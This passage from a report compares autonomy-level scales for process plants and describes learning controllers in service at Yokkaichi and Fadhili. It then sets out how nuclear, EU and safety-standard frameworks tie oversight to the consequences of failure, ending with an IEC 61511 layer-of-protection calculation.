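Yokogawa defines the levels differently. Its level 3 requires components that learn, adapt and optimise themselves in situations they weren't programmed for, while people coordinate them. At level 4, most subsystems run autonomously and in sync under specific conditions, and operators take control when those conditions aren't met. Yokogawa calls level 5, a plant that needs no people, "highly idealised", but imagines a further stage in which several autonomous plants coordinate along a supply chain.

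The last of these ladders comes from plant owners. WIB, an association of process-automation users based in The Hague, worked with NAMUR to redefine ARC's upper levels. They presented a first joint version in 2021 and completed a second in October 2023, according to *End User View on Autonomous Operations* (Litjens, 2024). Levels 1 and 2 count as foundations and have no description of their own.

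| Level | Gamer and Isaksson | ARC Advisory Group | Yokogawa | Litjens and colleagues (WIB/NAMUR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy, though many simple loops may run | People make all decisions and do all the work | Manual or semi-automatic | – |
| 1 | Decision support or remote assistance | Automation mainly supplies information | Manual or semi-automatic | Foundation |
| 2 | System takes over for limited periods when a person asks | Ordinary control loops | Control system runs most of production; people handle anything abnormal | Foundation |
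| 3 | System controls certain situations; people confirm or act as fallback | Programmed responses to most abnormal conditions | Some components learn and adapt; people coordinate them | Selected units need people only outside defined operating conditions |
| 4 | System fully controls certain situations and learns from past actions | System handles certain situations and notifies people | Most subsystems are autonomous and coordinated under specific conditions | Selected units run autonomously between planned shutdowns |
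| 5 | System fully controls all situations | People may not be needed at all | Whole plant runs without people | All units run autonomously between planned shutdowns, with no unexpected stops from breakdowns |

A plant that uses a mathematical model to predict and correct its process, but has no learning components, is at level 3 for WIB and NAMUR and level 2 for Yokogawa. Two plants' levels are therefore directly comparable only if they come from the same scale.

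The WIB/NAMUR definitions also depend on reliability. At level 4, breakdowns rarely shut the plant down, and at level 5 they never do so unexpectedly. Two plants with identical software and the same division of work between people and machines could be at different levels because one has older compressors.

### Working through the WIB/NAMUR matrices

Litjens and colleagues, from the food company Cargill, the chemical maker Nobian and Shell, thought ARC's descriptions were too general for deciding what to install in a plant. WIB and NAMUR therefore wrote three matrices. The first covers equipment (asset management), including machine design, sensor reliability and repair planning. The second covers process control (process management), with rows for subjects such as alarms, loop performance and operator training simulators. The third covers production management, from detailed scheduling to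 materials tracking.

Each row covers one subject. From left to right, its columns alternate between what a plant must do to reach the next level and what the plant looks like at that level. An engineer rates the plant by finding the description that fits it, and the next column lists the work needed to move up. This is a self-assessment, and the paper describes no outside check on the result.

The paper works through one row, on process control, using the example of an imaginary chemical company that starts at level 2. Its operators monitor the process through traditional control loops and intervene when necessary. The same steps can be applied to the propane column.

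To reach level 3, the company adds feedforward control, which responds to a measured disturbance before it affects the product, and control based on a predictive model. On the propane column, these controls would adjust reflux and steam as soon as the feed changes, before the tray temperature drifts. The process becomes more stable, both in steady running and when production rates change.

Start-up and shutdown still take a lot of manual work, so the company installs state-based automation to reach level 4. This detects whether the plant is starting, running normally or shutting down, and applies the rules for that state. The same reading can be normal in one state and dangerous in another. For example, feed should enter the column with the bottom valve shut during the first part of a start-up, while the base fills, but if this is still happening after three hours, it is an emergency. A program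 that tracks the state and how long it has lasted can distinguish the two situations, provided that an engineer has written in the time limit. Most process steps now run with minimal human involvement.

For level 5, the company prepares for important instruments to fail. When one does, the system can switch to a backup sensor or another control method and keep the plant running until the next planned shutdown. If a tray thermometer on the propane column failed, the controller could use the one on the next tray, or hold the reflux in a fixed proportion to the feed. Control loops also adjust themselves as conditions change.

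The last step depends on the system detecting that an instrument has failed. A broken wire is easy to detect, but the level instrument at Texas City kept sending a believable but wrong number, and the separate high-level alarm never sounded. Fallback software that relied on both would not have been triggered. At Level 5, the plant also keeps running in a degraded condition that would once have brought a person in to look, so a wrong diagnosis can do damage for longer.

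Nearly everything in this example follows rules that engineers write in advance. They define the states, the permitted actions and the fallback for each failed sensor, and only the self-adjusting loops come close to autonomy. ABB built a real system of this kind for Equinor's Aasta Hansteen gas field, 300 km off the Norwegian coast, where a single button now starts production. Isaksson and Gamer report that it saves about 5,000 operator clicks and up to 10 hours per start-up. They write that the key was automating what supplier and customer had learned over many years of running such platforms. This is level 4 on the process-control row, and it does not require machine learning.

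### One number for many parts

A plant that reaches level 5 in the process-control row is not necessarily a level 5 plant, because that row is only one of many. ARC expects different units and production lines on one site to be at different levels. WIB and NAMUR allow for this in their definitions, which refer to "selected" units at levels 3 and 4 and to all units at level 5. The definitions set no minimum number of selected units. A site with 20 units and rare breakdowns could therefore qualify for level 4 with anywhere from one to 19 autonomous units, but it would need all 20 for level 5.

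Litjens and colleagues give no formula for combining the three matrices. Suppose a plant is at level 4 for start-up control, level 3 for scheduling and level 2 for the reliability of its sensors. Its overall level could be the highest score (4), the average (3) or the lowest (2). The choice hardly matters to an owner planning investments, who can see from the weak row where to spend money, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding how closely to watch the plant. The start-up program acts on the sensor readings, so its high level makes the unreliable sensors more dangerous than they were when an operator was checking them against other readings. Neither the average nor the highest score shows this danger, and the lowest would suggest a plant with little automation to worry about.

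### Where plants put themselves

Most published figures on plants' levels come from asking people to rate their own companies. In *Industrial autonomy* (Control magazine, February 2020), Tom Fiske wrote that most process companies were at level 2 or below. *What Level Of Autonomous Operations Is Your Facility?* (Chemical Processing, October 2020) gave early results from an ARC survey in which over 45% of owner-operators put their best production plant at level 3. They rated planning, maintenance and raw materials handling lower. More than 35% expected their best plant to reach level 4 within two years.

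Five years later, things had changed less than they expected, at least among European specialists. NAMUR's general assembly of November 2025, on the theme of autonomous plants, drew 650 people, according to ifak's *Participation in NAMUR General Assembly 2025* (2025). Even so, most participants in a survey there placed themselves at level 2, according to *From control loop to learning system*, a trend report from ACHEMA, the process industry's trade fair.

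In March 2026 Schneider Electric, which sells automation systems, published a far more optimistic survey. The 400 energy and chemical executives surveyed in 12 countries rated their organisations at 3.52 on average on ARC's ladder and aimed for 4.02 by 2030, according to Control's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate*. Schneider Electric's earlier release, *Middle East Sets the Pace for Autonomous Operations in Energy Sector* (2025), said many organisations in the region claimed to operate at level 4.

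Part of the gap may be geographical, since the Gulf and Asia scored highest in Schneider's survey, but the respondents also differed. Automation specialists know which loops their operators still run by hand, while executives may be thinking of their newest unit or their strategy. Schneider also renamed level 3 "advancing maturity" and level 4 "high maturity" in its report, and if the executives saw those labels when they answered, few would have wanted to choose a lower one. For ordinary European chemical plants, the specialists' level 2 is more believable.

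Schneider converts a score of 3.52 out of 5 into "70% autonomy", which treats the levels as equal steps. Nothing in ARC's descriptions supports that. By the same arithmetic, a level 2 plant, with only ordinary control loops, would be 40% autonomous, although ARC finds no true autonomy below level 4.

### Learning controllers in service

A few plants have controllers that learned their behaviour, and these cases are better evidence than self-ratings. The Yokkaichi butadiene column has the longest detailed record. Operators used to adjust two of its valves about every 15 minutes. By 2026 an AI had been adjusting those valves in routine production for more than four years, a period that included regular maintenance shutdowns, with no problems caused by the model. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials, which owns the plant, gave these figures in an article in *Control* that Yokogawa sponsored.

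Sakura adds that operators spent six months reviewing the AI's suggestions before it could move the valves itself. Even then, fixed rules limited its moves, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. His principle was that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". According to Yokogawa, the two companies had also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. Plant staff said in a later interview with Yokogawa that the model keeps the liquid level within 5% of the target and that they would like to narrow this to about 2%.

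Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the model changed. Its 2023 announcement says the same control model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. The later interview page says a new, more stable version went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day trial. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, or the announcement may use "the same" loosely. The difference matters for oversight because a retrained model may behave differently from the one operators spent six months checking, even though the plant's level stays the same.

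The largest step up in scale is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several learning controllers there were jointly running the removal of acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa calls them agents, but like the Yokkaichi controller, they don't plan tasks or use tools. Engineers trained them on a simulator, evaluated them, and introduced them in three phases, keeping the existing control system's safety functions in place. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened much less often. The detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement, and Yokogawa didn't report how long the controllers had run continuously, so their record can't be compared with Yokkaichi's four years.

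Other projects are broader, but less has been published about their safeguards. At Covestro's polyester plant in Dormagen, Germany, one production line has run autonomously since June 2024, according to ACHEMA. The AI handles each order from acceptance through planning and manufacture to logistics, and adjusts control parameters itself. In Abu Dhabi, the national oil company's refining arm spent seven months testing AI-driven operation of a hydrotreater, a unit that uses hydrogen to remove impurities from fuels. Soyka (2026), in *Global Autonomous Adoption*, describes the test as a proof of concept that moved from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous operation, and reports lower energy use and costs but gives no figures.

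Most of these results come from suppliers and their customers, who have little reason to publicise a controller they had to remove. The results do show that learning controllers can run real equipment for years, at least on a well-chosen task with conventional protection around it, but not that the plants have reached the upper levels. The learning component at Yokkaichi controls two valves, and Yokogawa's own scale would put a plant with selected learning components at level 3.

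### Maturity models and risk scales

All these ladders, from ABB's to the WIB/NAMUR matrices, are maturity models. They describe stages of development towards a goal, and a higher number means that a company has got further. According to Litjens, the WIB/NAMUR matrices are meant to help owners plan the steps to their desired level and give them a basis for discussions with suppliers. NAMUR's *WG-PRAXIS „Remote or autonomous operation projects“ published* (2022) calls the levels "target states". Litjens and colleagues write that most of the work between one level and the next consists of adding functions that reduce human interaction.

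Litjens expects greater autonomy to bring more consistent operation, fewer mistakes, less night work and fewer people in hazardous areas. Having fewer people in hazardous areas would have saved lives at Texas City. But ACHEMA says the highest level is not automatically the most sensible one economically, and Gamer and Isaksson expect risk and liability to influence the level a company chooses. These considerations help an owner choose a level, but they don't specify what extra control to add as the level rises.

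On a risk scale, a higher number means that more could go wrong and brings stricter requirements. Risk scales and maturity scales therefore give companies opposite incentives. An executive gains by reporting level 4 in a maturity survey. If level 4 meant an independent inspection every year, the same executive would have good reason to argue that the plant was at level 3. Ratings collected to measure maturity are therefore a poor basis for assessing risk, even when the levels are defined identically.

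None of the level definitions from ABB, ARC, Yokogawa or WIB and NAMUR requires stricter oversight at higher levels. None makes an approval, independent test or audit compulsory at level 4 but not at level 3. Human supervision decreases as the level rises, because that is what the levels measure. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, expects that higher levels may need more scrutiny.

The problem is clearest with responsibility, which the level descriptions assign only at the lower levels, where it was already obvious. ZVEI's *Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Automation* (2021), written by a German industry working group, lists the human role at each level of ABB's ladder. At levels 1 and 2, people have "full responsibility". At level 3 they confirm the system's solutions, at level 4 they can supervise or intervene in an emergency, and at level 5 they need not be present. The word "responsibility"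 doesn't appear after level 2. Yokogawa likewise states that a human is responsible for safe operation at level 2, but doesn't state this for any higher level. Gamer and Isaksson acknowledge that the legal questions about accidents under a system's control were not yet settled.

Some technical requirements do become stricter at higher levels. Gamer and Isaksson's level 3 requires complete automatic monitoring of the surroundings, and the WIB/NAMUR matrices call for more robust sensors and fallback strategies. These measures can make a plant safer, and a regulator might well ask for them too, but the ladders include them so that the system can run without people. Litjens and colleagues rule out any compromise on safety, but they apply this condition to every level, so it doesn't distinguish one level from another.

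The safeguards at Yokkaichi came from the companies running the project and from the plant's existing protection. ACHEMA says that the safety functions required by IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, remain a separate layer however autonomous a plant becomes. The Yokkaichi project fits the rule that more autonomy needs stronger governance, because its engineers checked the AI for six months before letting it move a valve and kept it within fixed limits afterwards. But a competitor could install the same controller without the six months of checking and claim the same level on any of these scales.

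## How regulators tie the level to oversight

Nuclear regulators have gone furthest in linking a system's autonomy to how closely they examine it before a company may run it, although most of what they have written about this is planning or advice. European law and cybersecurity guidance apply to AI in industrial plants in other ways.

### The NRC's five levels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors. By 2023 it expected that within a few years companies would ask for permission to use AI, so it published a plan to prepare its staff. The plan includes five levels of AI and autonomy.

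| Level | Who decides | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | People and conventional automation | Nothing |
| 1: Insight | A person, with help from a machine | Optimises, guides or handles business processes, with no effect on plant safety, security or control |
| 2: Collaboration | A person, with recommendations from a machine | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control; a person checks them and carries them out |
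| 3: Operation | A machine, under human supervision | Makes decisions and operates equipment in ways that could affect safety, security or control |
| 4: Fully autonomous | A machine, without human intervention | Operates, controls and adapts without relying on people, in ways that could affect safety, security or control |

The NRC calls these levels "notional". They describe possible uses but don't authorise them, so a company with a level 3 system would still need whatever approval the regulations require.

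The levels cover only AI. A conventional reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down without anyone's approval, is therefore at level 0, along with a valve that a worker turns by hand. This fits the distinction between automation and autonomy, but it puts some of the plant's most important automatic equipment at level 0.

The NRC's scale combines autonomy with the consequences of a mistake. A person makes the decision at both level 1 and level 2, and the main difference is whether a mistake could affect safety. At level 3 the machine makes the decision under human supervision, and at level 4 it does so without supervision. An AI that ran an office building's heating with nobody watching would have no obvious place on the scale, because it would be as autonomous as a level 4 system but as harmless as a level 1 system.

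The NRC says that people step in and supervise less at the higher levels, which "therefore, may require greater regulatory scrutiny". By writing "may", the agency avoids committing itself to examining every level 3 system more closely than every level 2 system. It adds that it will consider "multiple criteria" when deciding how involved to be at each level.

The strategic plan cannot create duties for the companies that the NRC regulates, because only laws, regulations, licences and orders bind them. The plan lists 15 technical subjects that reviewers might need to examine, including explainability, bias and data drift (a gradual change in the data a model receives), but it does not assign any of them to a level. An applicant therefore cannot tell from the plan what a level 3 system needs that a level 2 system does not.

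### The argument behind the principle

The NRC fits its reasoning into the word "therefore". Written out in full, with a point about response time that Lee and White add in the three regulators' joint paper, the argument is:

1. At a higher level, people take less part in each decision.
2. People catch some of a system's errors before those errors take effect.
3. When a system acts by itself, people may also have less time to respond to a fault.
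4. The plant has to remain at least as safe as before.
5. So something else has to replace the protection that people gave, such as more testing, tighter limits, closer monitoring or an independent safeguard.

The first premise is true by definition, since human involvement is what the levels rank. How much follows from it depends on how many errors people really catch. Suppose an AI proposes set points and gets a fraction *e* of them wrong, and the operator catches a share *c* of the wrong ones. The fraction of decisions that reach the plant as errors is then

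*e* × (1 − *c*).

If the AI errs once in 1,000 decisions and the operator catches 90% of the errors, one decision in 10,000 goes wrong in the plant. Removing the operator raises that to one in 1,000. To get back to the old rate, the designers must either make the AI ten times as reliable or add a safeguard that catches 90% of its errors. But if the operator was catching only 10% of the errors, about one decision in 1,100 was already going wrong, so removing the operator changes little.

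The argument therefore justifies extra assurance in proportion to what the person was contributing, which the level doesn't measure. If an operator approves every recommendation without reading it, a level 2 system is about as risky as a level 3 one and already needs nearly the same safeguards. How well people catch errors is an empirical question, but the start-up at Texas City shows that a person's presence doesn't guarantee that they will be caught.

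The time available to correct an error also varies, both between levels and within them. At level 2, a bad recommendation has no effect until someone acts on it. At level 3, the supervisor has to step in after the machine acts and before the harm occurs. With one level 3 controller, a slightly wrong reflux flow on a distillation column might spoil the product over an hour, while with another, a fault in fast-moving equipment can do damage in seconds.

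The fourth premise concerns the consequences of errors. If an error does almost no harm, a plant can accept ten times as many and still be safe enough, so nothing has to replace the operator. The principle holds when errors matter, people were catching a fair share of them, and nothing else was already doing so. The word "may" is right because the principle depends on these conditions.

### Consequence as a second axis

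In 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators separated autonomy from the significance of a failure. Lee and White plot AI systems with autonomy on the horizontal axis and the significance of a failure on the vertical axis. They merge the NRC's four AI levels into two, with insight and collaboration on the left and operation and full autonomy on the right, which produces four regions.

| Region | Autonomy | Effect of a failure on safety or security | What the regulators expect |
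|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower | Minimal or none | There may be more flexibility in how companies deploy the system |
| 2 | Higher | Minimal or none | People may have less time to step in, and the model needs upkeep so that its performance doesn't decline |
| 3 | Lower | Could be significant | People can check the output before using it, and the checking has to be robust because a hidden error could do serious harm |
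| 4 | Higher | Could be significant | People may be unable to check in time, so the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to contain its failures |

Region 3 includes tools that help engineers design or maintain safety systems. If several reactors use the same tool, one flaw in it can put the same fault into all of them, even though the tool doesn't operate plant equipment itself. Region 4 might include AI-optimised control and protection algorithms.

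The NRC's plan tied "greater regulatory scrutiny" to higher autonomy. Lee and White instead tie the potential for "greater scrutiny" to the other axis, the significance of a failure. They say mainly that with more autonomy, people check less and have less time. The change matters most for region 3, where a design tool that only advises could deserve closer scrutiny than a region 2 system that runs by itself, although ranking by autonomy level alone would reverse that order.

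The regulators' main example shows how hard it can be to judge significance. An operator installs an AI to analyse maintenance data from a reactor's turbine and identify maintenance jobs to cut. This can affect reactor safety even though the turbine is not a safety system and the AI controls nothing. Less maintenance can make the turbine trip (shut down automatically) more often without good reason. Turbine trips can lead to reactor trips, and each reactor trip calls on the reactor's safety systems, which a plant should not stress unduly.

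Suppose, for illustration, that the reactor protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. If the maintenance cuts raise the number of reactor trips from one a year to three, the expected number of failures rises from one to three per 10,000 years, although nobody has altered the protection system.

Human approval gives little protection here. An engineer could review every proposed maintenance cut and find each one reasonable, because the harm appears only later, as a slow rise in trips. The useful safeguard is to track trips after the change and restore the maintenance if they increase. The tool also shows a weakness in the NRC's levels. Its buyer would naturally put it at level 1, which is for uses that don't affect plant safety, but determining whether it belongs there is the purpose of the assessment.

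Autonomy can also lower risk. Lee and White describe workers who handle hazardous material in a glove box, a sealed container with gloves built into its wall. An AI doing this work might damage the container, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers would avoid. Designers would still have to plan how to recover from a failure. But a rule that automatically made higher autonomy harder to approve could keep these workers in danger.

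Where failure would have serious consequences, the regulators' general advice follows old engineering practice in recommending the simplest technology that will do the job and independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends wholly on the AI. They write that in some uses the consequences may be so severe that a company would find it very hard to justify AI at all. They also warn that once a machine makes decisions, the person beside it "may or may not be responsible" for what it does, which affects how regulators license reactor operators.

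The chart has limits as a tool for setting controls. Lee and White don't say where minimal failure becomes significant, how to quantify the risk, or whether region 2 or region 3 needs more oversight. Their description of region 4 implies that a company should assign the region before counting the surrounding safeguards, because those safeguards are one of the two remedies they offer for that region. The document is neither a requirement nor guidance from any of the three agencies, and approval by one doesn't oblige the others to agree.

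### What the NRC did after 2023

In its plan, the NRC promised to set suitable requirements "for varying degrees of AI and autonomy". It first checked whether its existing rules already covered AI. In June 2023 it began reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations, and it published the result in October 2024. Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist, said at a public event that the regulations were "fairly flexible enough to adapt", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

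The review still found 71 guides with possible gaps, which Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, sorts into eight categories. One is "implied manual actions", where a guide implies that a person performs an action. Others concern periodic testing, software for critical applications, and start-up test programmes that may leave the AI out.

Some guides describe how to keep radiation low and oxygen sufficient for operators in the control room, and the same measures generally protect critical equipment too. Nuclear Engineering International explains that if a plant ran autonomously, this guidance might need to concentrate on the equipment. Some rules written for a staffed plant lose their purpose when the staff leave, rather than automatically becoming stricter, and someone has to review them to find out which ones also protected something else.

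A working group then compared nine ways to fill the gaps. By September 2025 it preferred forms of guidance ranging from an internal desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide on AI. The options it considered least desirable included new rulemaking, doing nothing, revising the old guides one by one, and relying on industry standards, which didn't readily address the gaps. Dennis also acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

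The eight categories are based on the technical function that AI might affect, not on its level of autonomy, and the group recommended that each subject area choose the kind of guidance that suits its own uses. In November 2026, the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page still described the agency's framework as generally sufficient, with some areas where clarification might help. The page explains that a September 2026 executive order told the agency to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the new name doesn't indicate a more capable or more autonomous technology.

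International work has moved slowly too. According to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, completed in August 2025, American, French and German organisations planned to finalise a proposal that year on principles for AI-enabled autonomy. In November 2026, the NRC described the three-way project more narrowly, as a method for regulators to use language-processing software on documents such as event reports. The national report also mentions technical exchanges, a 2024 meeting on near-term uses of AI, and forthcoming documents at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. These help regulators compare experience, but they don't give plant operators an automation level or a list of controls.

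Stephen Saunders, a communications analyst, has criticised the NRC's approach for more than two years. In an opinion article for Fierce Network, he argues that the agency was wrong to treat AI as another software component, because AI learns, changes and fails differently from conventional software. He welcomes the agency's newer research but notes a proposal to cut its 2027 budget by about 8% and remove nearly 200 posts. The gaps in the guides give his technical complaint some support. His point about staffing applies to any version of the principle, because greater scrutiny takes reviewers' time, whatever triggers it.

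AI has spread through the American nuclear industry at low levels of automation. The operators of most of the country's 94 reactors have accepted an offer to bring AI into their operations, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One product, launched in August 2026, is an assistant for nuclear plant staff. Such an assistant would usually be at level 1 or 2, where a scale based on autonomy requires the least oversight. The turbine example is a reason to examine how staff use its answers.

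### Microreactors: consequence decides who may use autonomy

The NRC's most concrete rules on autonomy come from its work on small reactors rather than its AI programme. Microreactors, typically below about 20 megawatts, are units that a factory can build and ship to remote sites. Owners would like to run many of them with few or no staff on site. In May 2026, the NRC proposed new licensing rules for them, called Part 57 (NRC, 2026).

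A design has to pass two tests before it can use these rules. In the first, the applicant must show that a severe accident would give a member of the public at the worst spot outside the site a dose below 1 rem (10 millisieverts), even if nobody took protective action. The second test limits the amount of fuel, which restricts the heat it gives off after shutdown and the material that could escape. Six design attributes support the tests, including control of the nuclear reaction and removal of heat. An applicant whose design fails either test can still apply under other rules.

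Even a test based purely on consequence leaves room for judgement, because applicants can calculate the dose in two ways. They can assume a severe release, however improbable, which keeps the analysis simple and cautious, or they can study credible accidents in more detail. The NRC notes that two identical reactors could end up with different site boundaries and different equipment classed as safety-related, depending on the method.

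If a reactor passes, the applicant may propose remote operation and for the reactor to perform both operations and safety functions autonomously. Many other requirements also become lighter. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* lists staffing and qualifications adjusted to operators' smaller role, and targeted inspections instead of a full-time inspector on site. According to POWER Magazine, a single licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. Part 53, a broader set of rules for advanced reactors, has been in force since 29 April 2026. It already allows reactor operators to work under a general licence, which covers everyone who meets its conditions without an individual application, according to slides from the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association.

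This is consistent with the argument behind the principle, even though more autonomy comes with less oversight. If a reactor stays within the dose limit when no operator does anything, operators provide little of the protection, so removing them leaves little to replace. The assurance comes from the entry tests and the physical design. Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026) explains that the NRC still applies its basic standard, which requires the agency to find reasonable assurance that the reactor adequately protects public health and safety.

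A possible objection is that an autonomous controller can take a harmful action as well as fail to act. The cautious form of the dose test covers much of this risk because it assumes a severe release, however unlikely. The analysis of credible accidents covers it only if the applicant thinks of the ways the controller could go wrong. The NRC asked the public for comments on remote and autonomous operation, so it still considered the matter open.

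In one place, the proposal does make a control stricter because people are absent. Some microreactors will use uranium that is more highly enriched than ordinary reactor fuel. A site with no personnel would have to take a physical inventory of this material at least every six months, instead of the usual 12. The NRC wants extra assurance that none of it has been lost or diverted. Staff on site would presumably notice some kinds of interference, and more frequent counting makes up for their absence. This is the most defensible form of the principle, because a specific control replaces a specific thing that people did.

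Part 57 would be binding once final, but it was apparently still a proposal in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the 2025 executive order that also called for the microreactor rules. Meanwhile, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reported in September that engineers at Purdue University had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States.

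### European law and cybersecurity guidance

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, covers a much wider range of equipment. If a system performs a safety function and its behaviour evolves through machine learning, an independent body has to assess it before the manufacturer can sell it. An example is a learned vision system that stops a robot when a person comes near. Manufacturers of most other machinery can assess their own products. The requirement for independent assessment doesn't depend on how many decisions the machine makes without a person.

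The regulation's design rules do address autonomy. A machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space, which amounts to a legal requirement for an operating envelope. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines such as driverless trucks must let a supervisor receive information from them and stop them remotely. However, the regulation has no scale of autonomy levels with requirements that increase at each level.

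The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also bases oversight on the possible consequences. Its strict duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, or in certain regulated products that need an outside assessment. A system that monitors water pressure can be high-risk even if it decides very little. Chemical works and refineries are not on the list of utilities, so their AI would normally be high-risk only as a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment.

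Once the Act classes a system as high-risk, it requires human oversight commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. This is the closest that binding law comes to the principle, but the Act doesn't define levels of autonomy or say how much oversight each would need. The Act also limits autonomy by requiring that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and override or stop it where appropriate. A system designed to work without any human oversight, like those at the NRC's level 4, would be hard to reconcile with that duty, however thoroughly its maker had tested it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

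In December 2025, American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in several other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The agencies advise plant owners to keep people involved in important decisions, to make sure that an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations, and not to let large language models make safety decisions. Much of this advice limits a system's autonomy rather than setting out what would make more autonomy acceptable. The guidance is not legally binding.

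| Rule or document | What brings stricter treatment | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| NRC strategic plan | Autonomy, with effects on safety built into the levels | No |
| Lee and White | Both, on separate axes | No |
| NRC proposed Part 57 | Consequence decides which reactors qualify; the absence of staff tightens one control | Only once final |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Learned behaviour combined with a safety function | Yes, from January 2027 |
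| EU AI Act | Consequence decides what is high-risk; autonomy then affects human oversight | Yes, with duties phased in |
| Cyber agencies' principles | Mainly consequence, with advice to keep people involved | No |

These rules leave a lot to the company. A European chemical plant could install an AI controller like the one at Yokkaichi on a distillation column and keep its existing alarms and trips. Those would still perform the safety functions, so the Machinery Regulation's outside assessment would not apply. The AI Act's high-risk duties probably wouldn't either, although a lawyer could argue that a malfunction might endanger people despite the trips. Under these two laws, the company could then let the AI move the valves on its first day. If the plant held large quantities of dangerous substances, EU law on major accidents would still require the company to take all necessary measures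 to prevent one. That duty is based on what could go wrong on the column, and it applies whether a person, a simple loop or an AI moves the valves.

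## Why process safety sets controls by consequence

Engineers decide how much protection a column needs by asking what would happen if a function failed, how often the plant would need that function, and what else could stop the accident. Replacing a person with a machine affects that decision only if it changes one of the answers.

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical and electronic safety systems in all industries, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) is the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, which India adopted unchanged. The current edition, published in 2016 and amended in 2017 (IEC, 2026), keeps the same four safety integrity levels.

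### From a possible accident to an integrity level

Under IEC 61511, a team first lists the hazardous events that could occur at the plant, including those caused by human error. The list has to cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as steady running. For each event, the team estimates the likelihood and consequences, and works out how much more risk reduction the plant needs. It then divides that reduction among protection layers, which are separate means of preventing or limiting the accident. An alarm with an operator's response can be one layer and a relief valve another. The safety instrumented system has to provide whatever reduction the other layers don't, and this amount determines its safety integrity level (SIL).

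| SIL | Probability that the function fails when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to just under 0.1 | Over 10, up to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to just under 0.01 | Over 100, up to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to just under 0.001 | Over 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to just under 0.0001 | Over 10,000, up to 100,000 |

A demand is an occasion when a safety function has to act. Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, explains SIL 2 as at most one dangerous failure in 100 demands. Functions that work continuously have a separate set of bands, measured in dangerous failures per hour.

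The 2003 edition tells companies to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because such reliability is hard to achieve and harder to maintain for the life of a plant. They should first consider making the process itself less hazardous or adding another layer.

Neither standard specifies how rare an accident must be. The company or its regulator sets that target, and in many countries the accepted principle is to keep adding protection until the cost is out of proportion to the risk it removes. Two companies could therefore give identical columns different SILs.

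A company has to show more than the probability of failure. Engineers can estimate how often worn-out parts will fail, but design mistakes, such as a wrong limit in the program, don't follow a known rate. The voting draft for the next edition of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), deals with such mistakes by requiring particular working methods. A company that meets every requirement may claim the target probability, even though nobody can measure how much design mistakes contribute to it. The requirements cover specification, testing, maintenance and later changes, and the draft adds rules on how independent the people who check the work must be. Together these requirements amount to governance, and they apply because of the risk that the function has to reduce.

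### Counting the layers

Many companies use layer of protection analysis to estimate how often an accident would occur. An analyst pairs one initiating event with one accident it could cause, then multiplies the event's yearly frequency by the probability that each protection layer fails. The inputs are usually rough, often rounded to the nearest power of ten.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's safety regulator, adds that each layer must be able to prevent the unsafe state on its own, and that the company must have documents to prove it. An operator counts as a layer only if the plant provides for detecting the problem, working out what to do and doing it.

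As an illustration, suppose that a dangerous pressure rise starts in a vessel 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. The operator's response to the alarm fails 1 time in 10, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The company will accept one accident in a million years. If *p* is the probability that the safety function fails when needed, then

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × *p* ≤ 0.000001, so *p* ≤ 0.005.

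The function may fail at most once in 200 demands (0.5%), which is in the SIL 2 band. The engineers need to specify this number as well as the band, because a function that failed on 0.9% of demands would also be SIL 2 but miss the target.

Now suppose that automation replaces the operator and the analyst gives it no credit as a protection layer. The factor of 0.1 disappears:

0.2 × 0.01 × *p* ≤ 0.000001, so *p* ≤ 0.0005.

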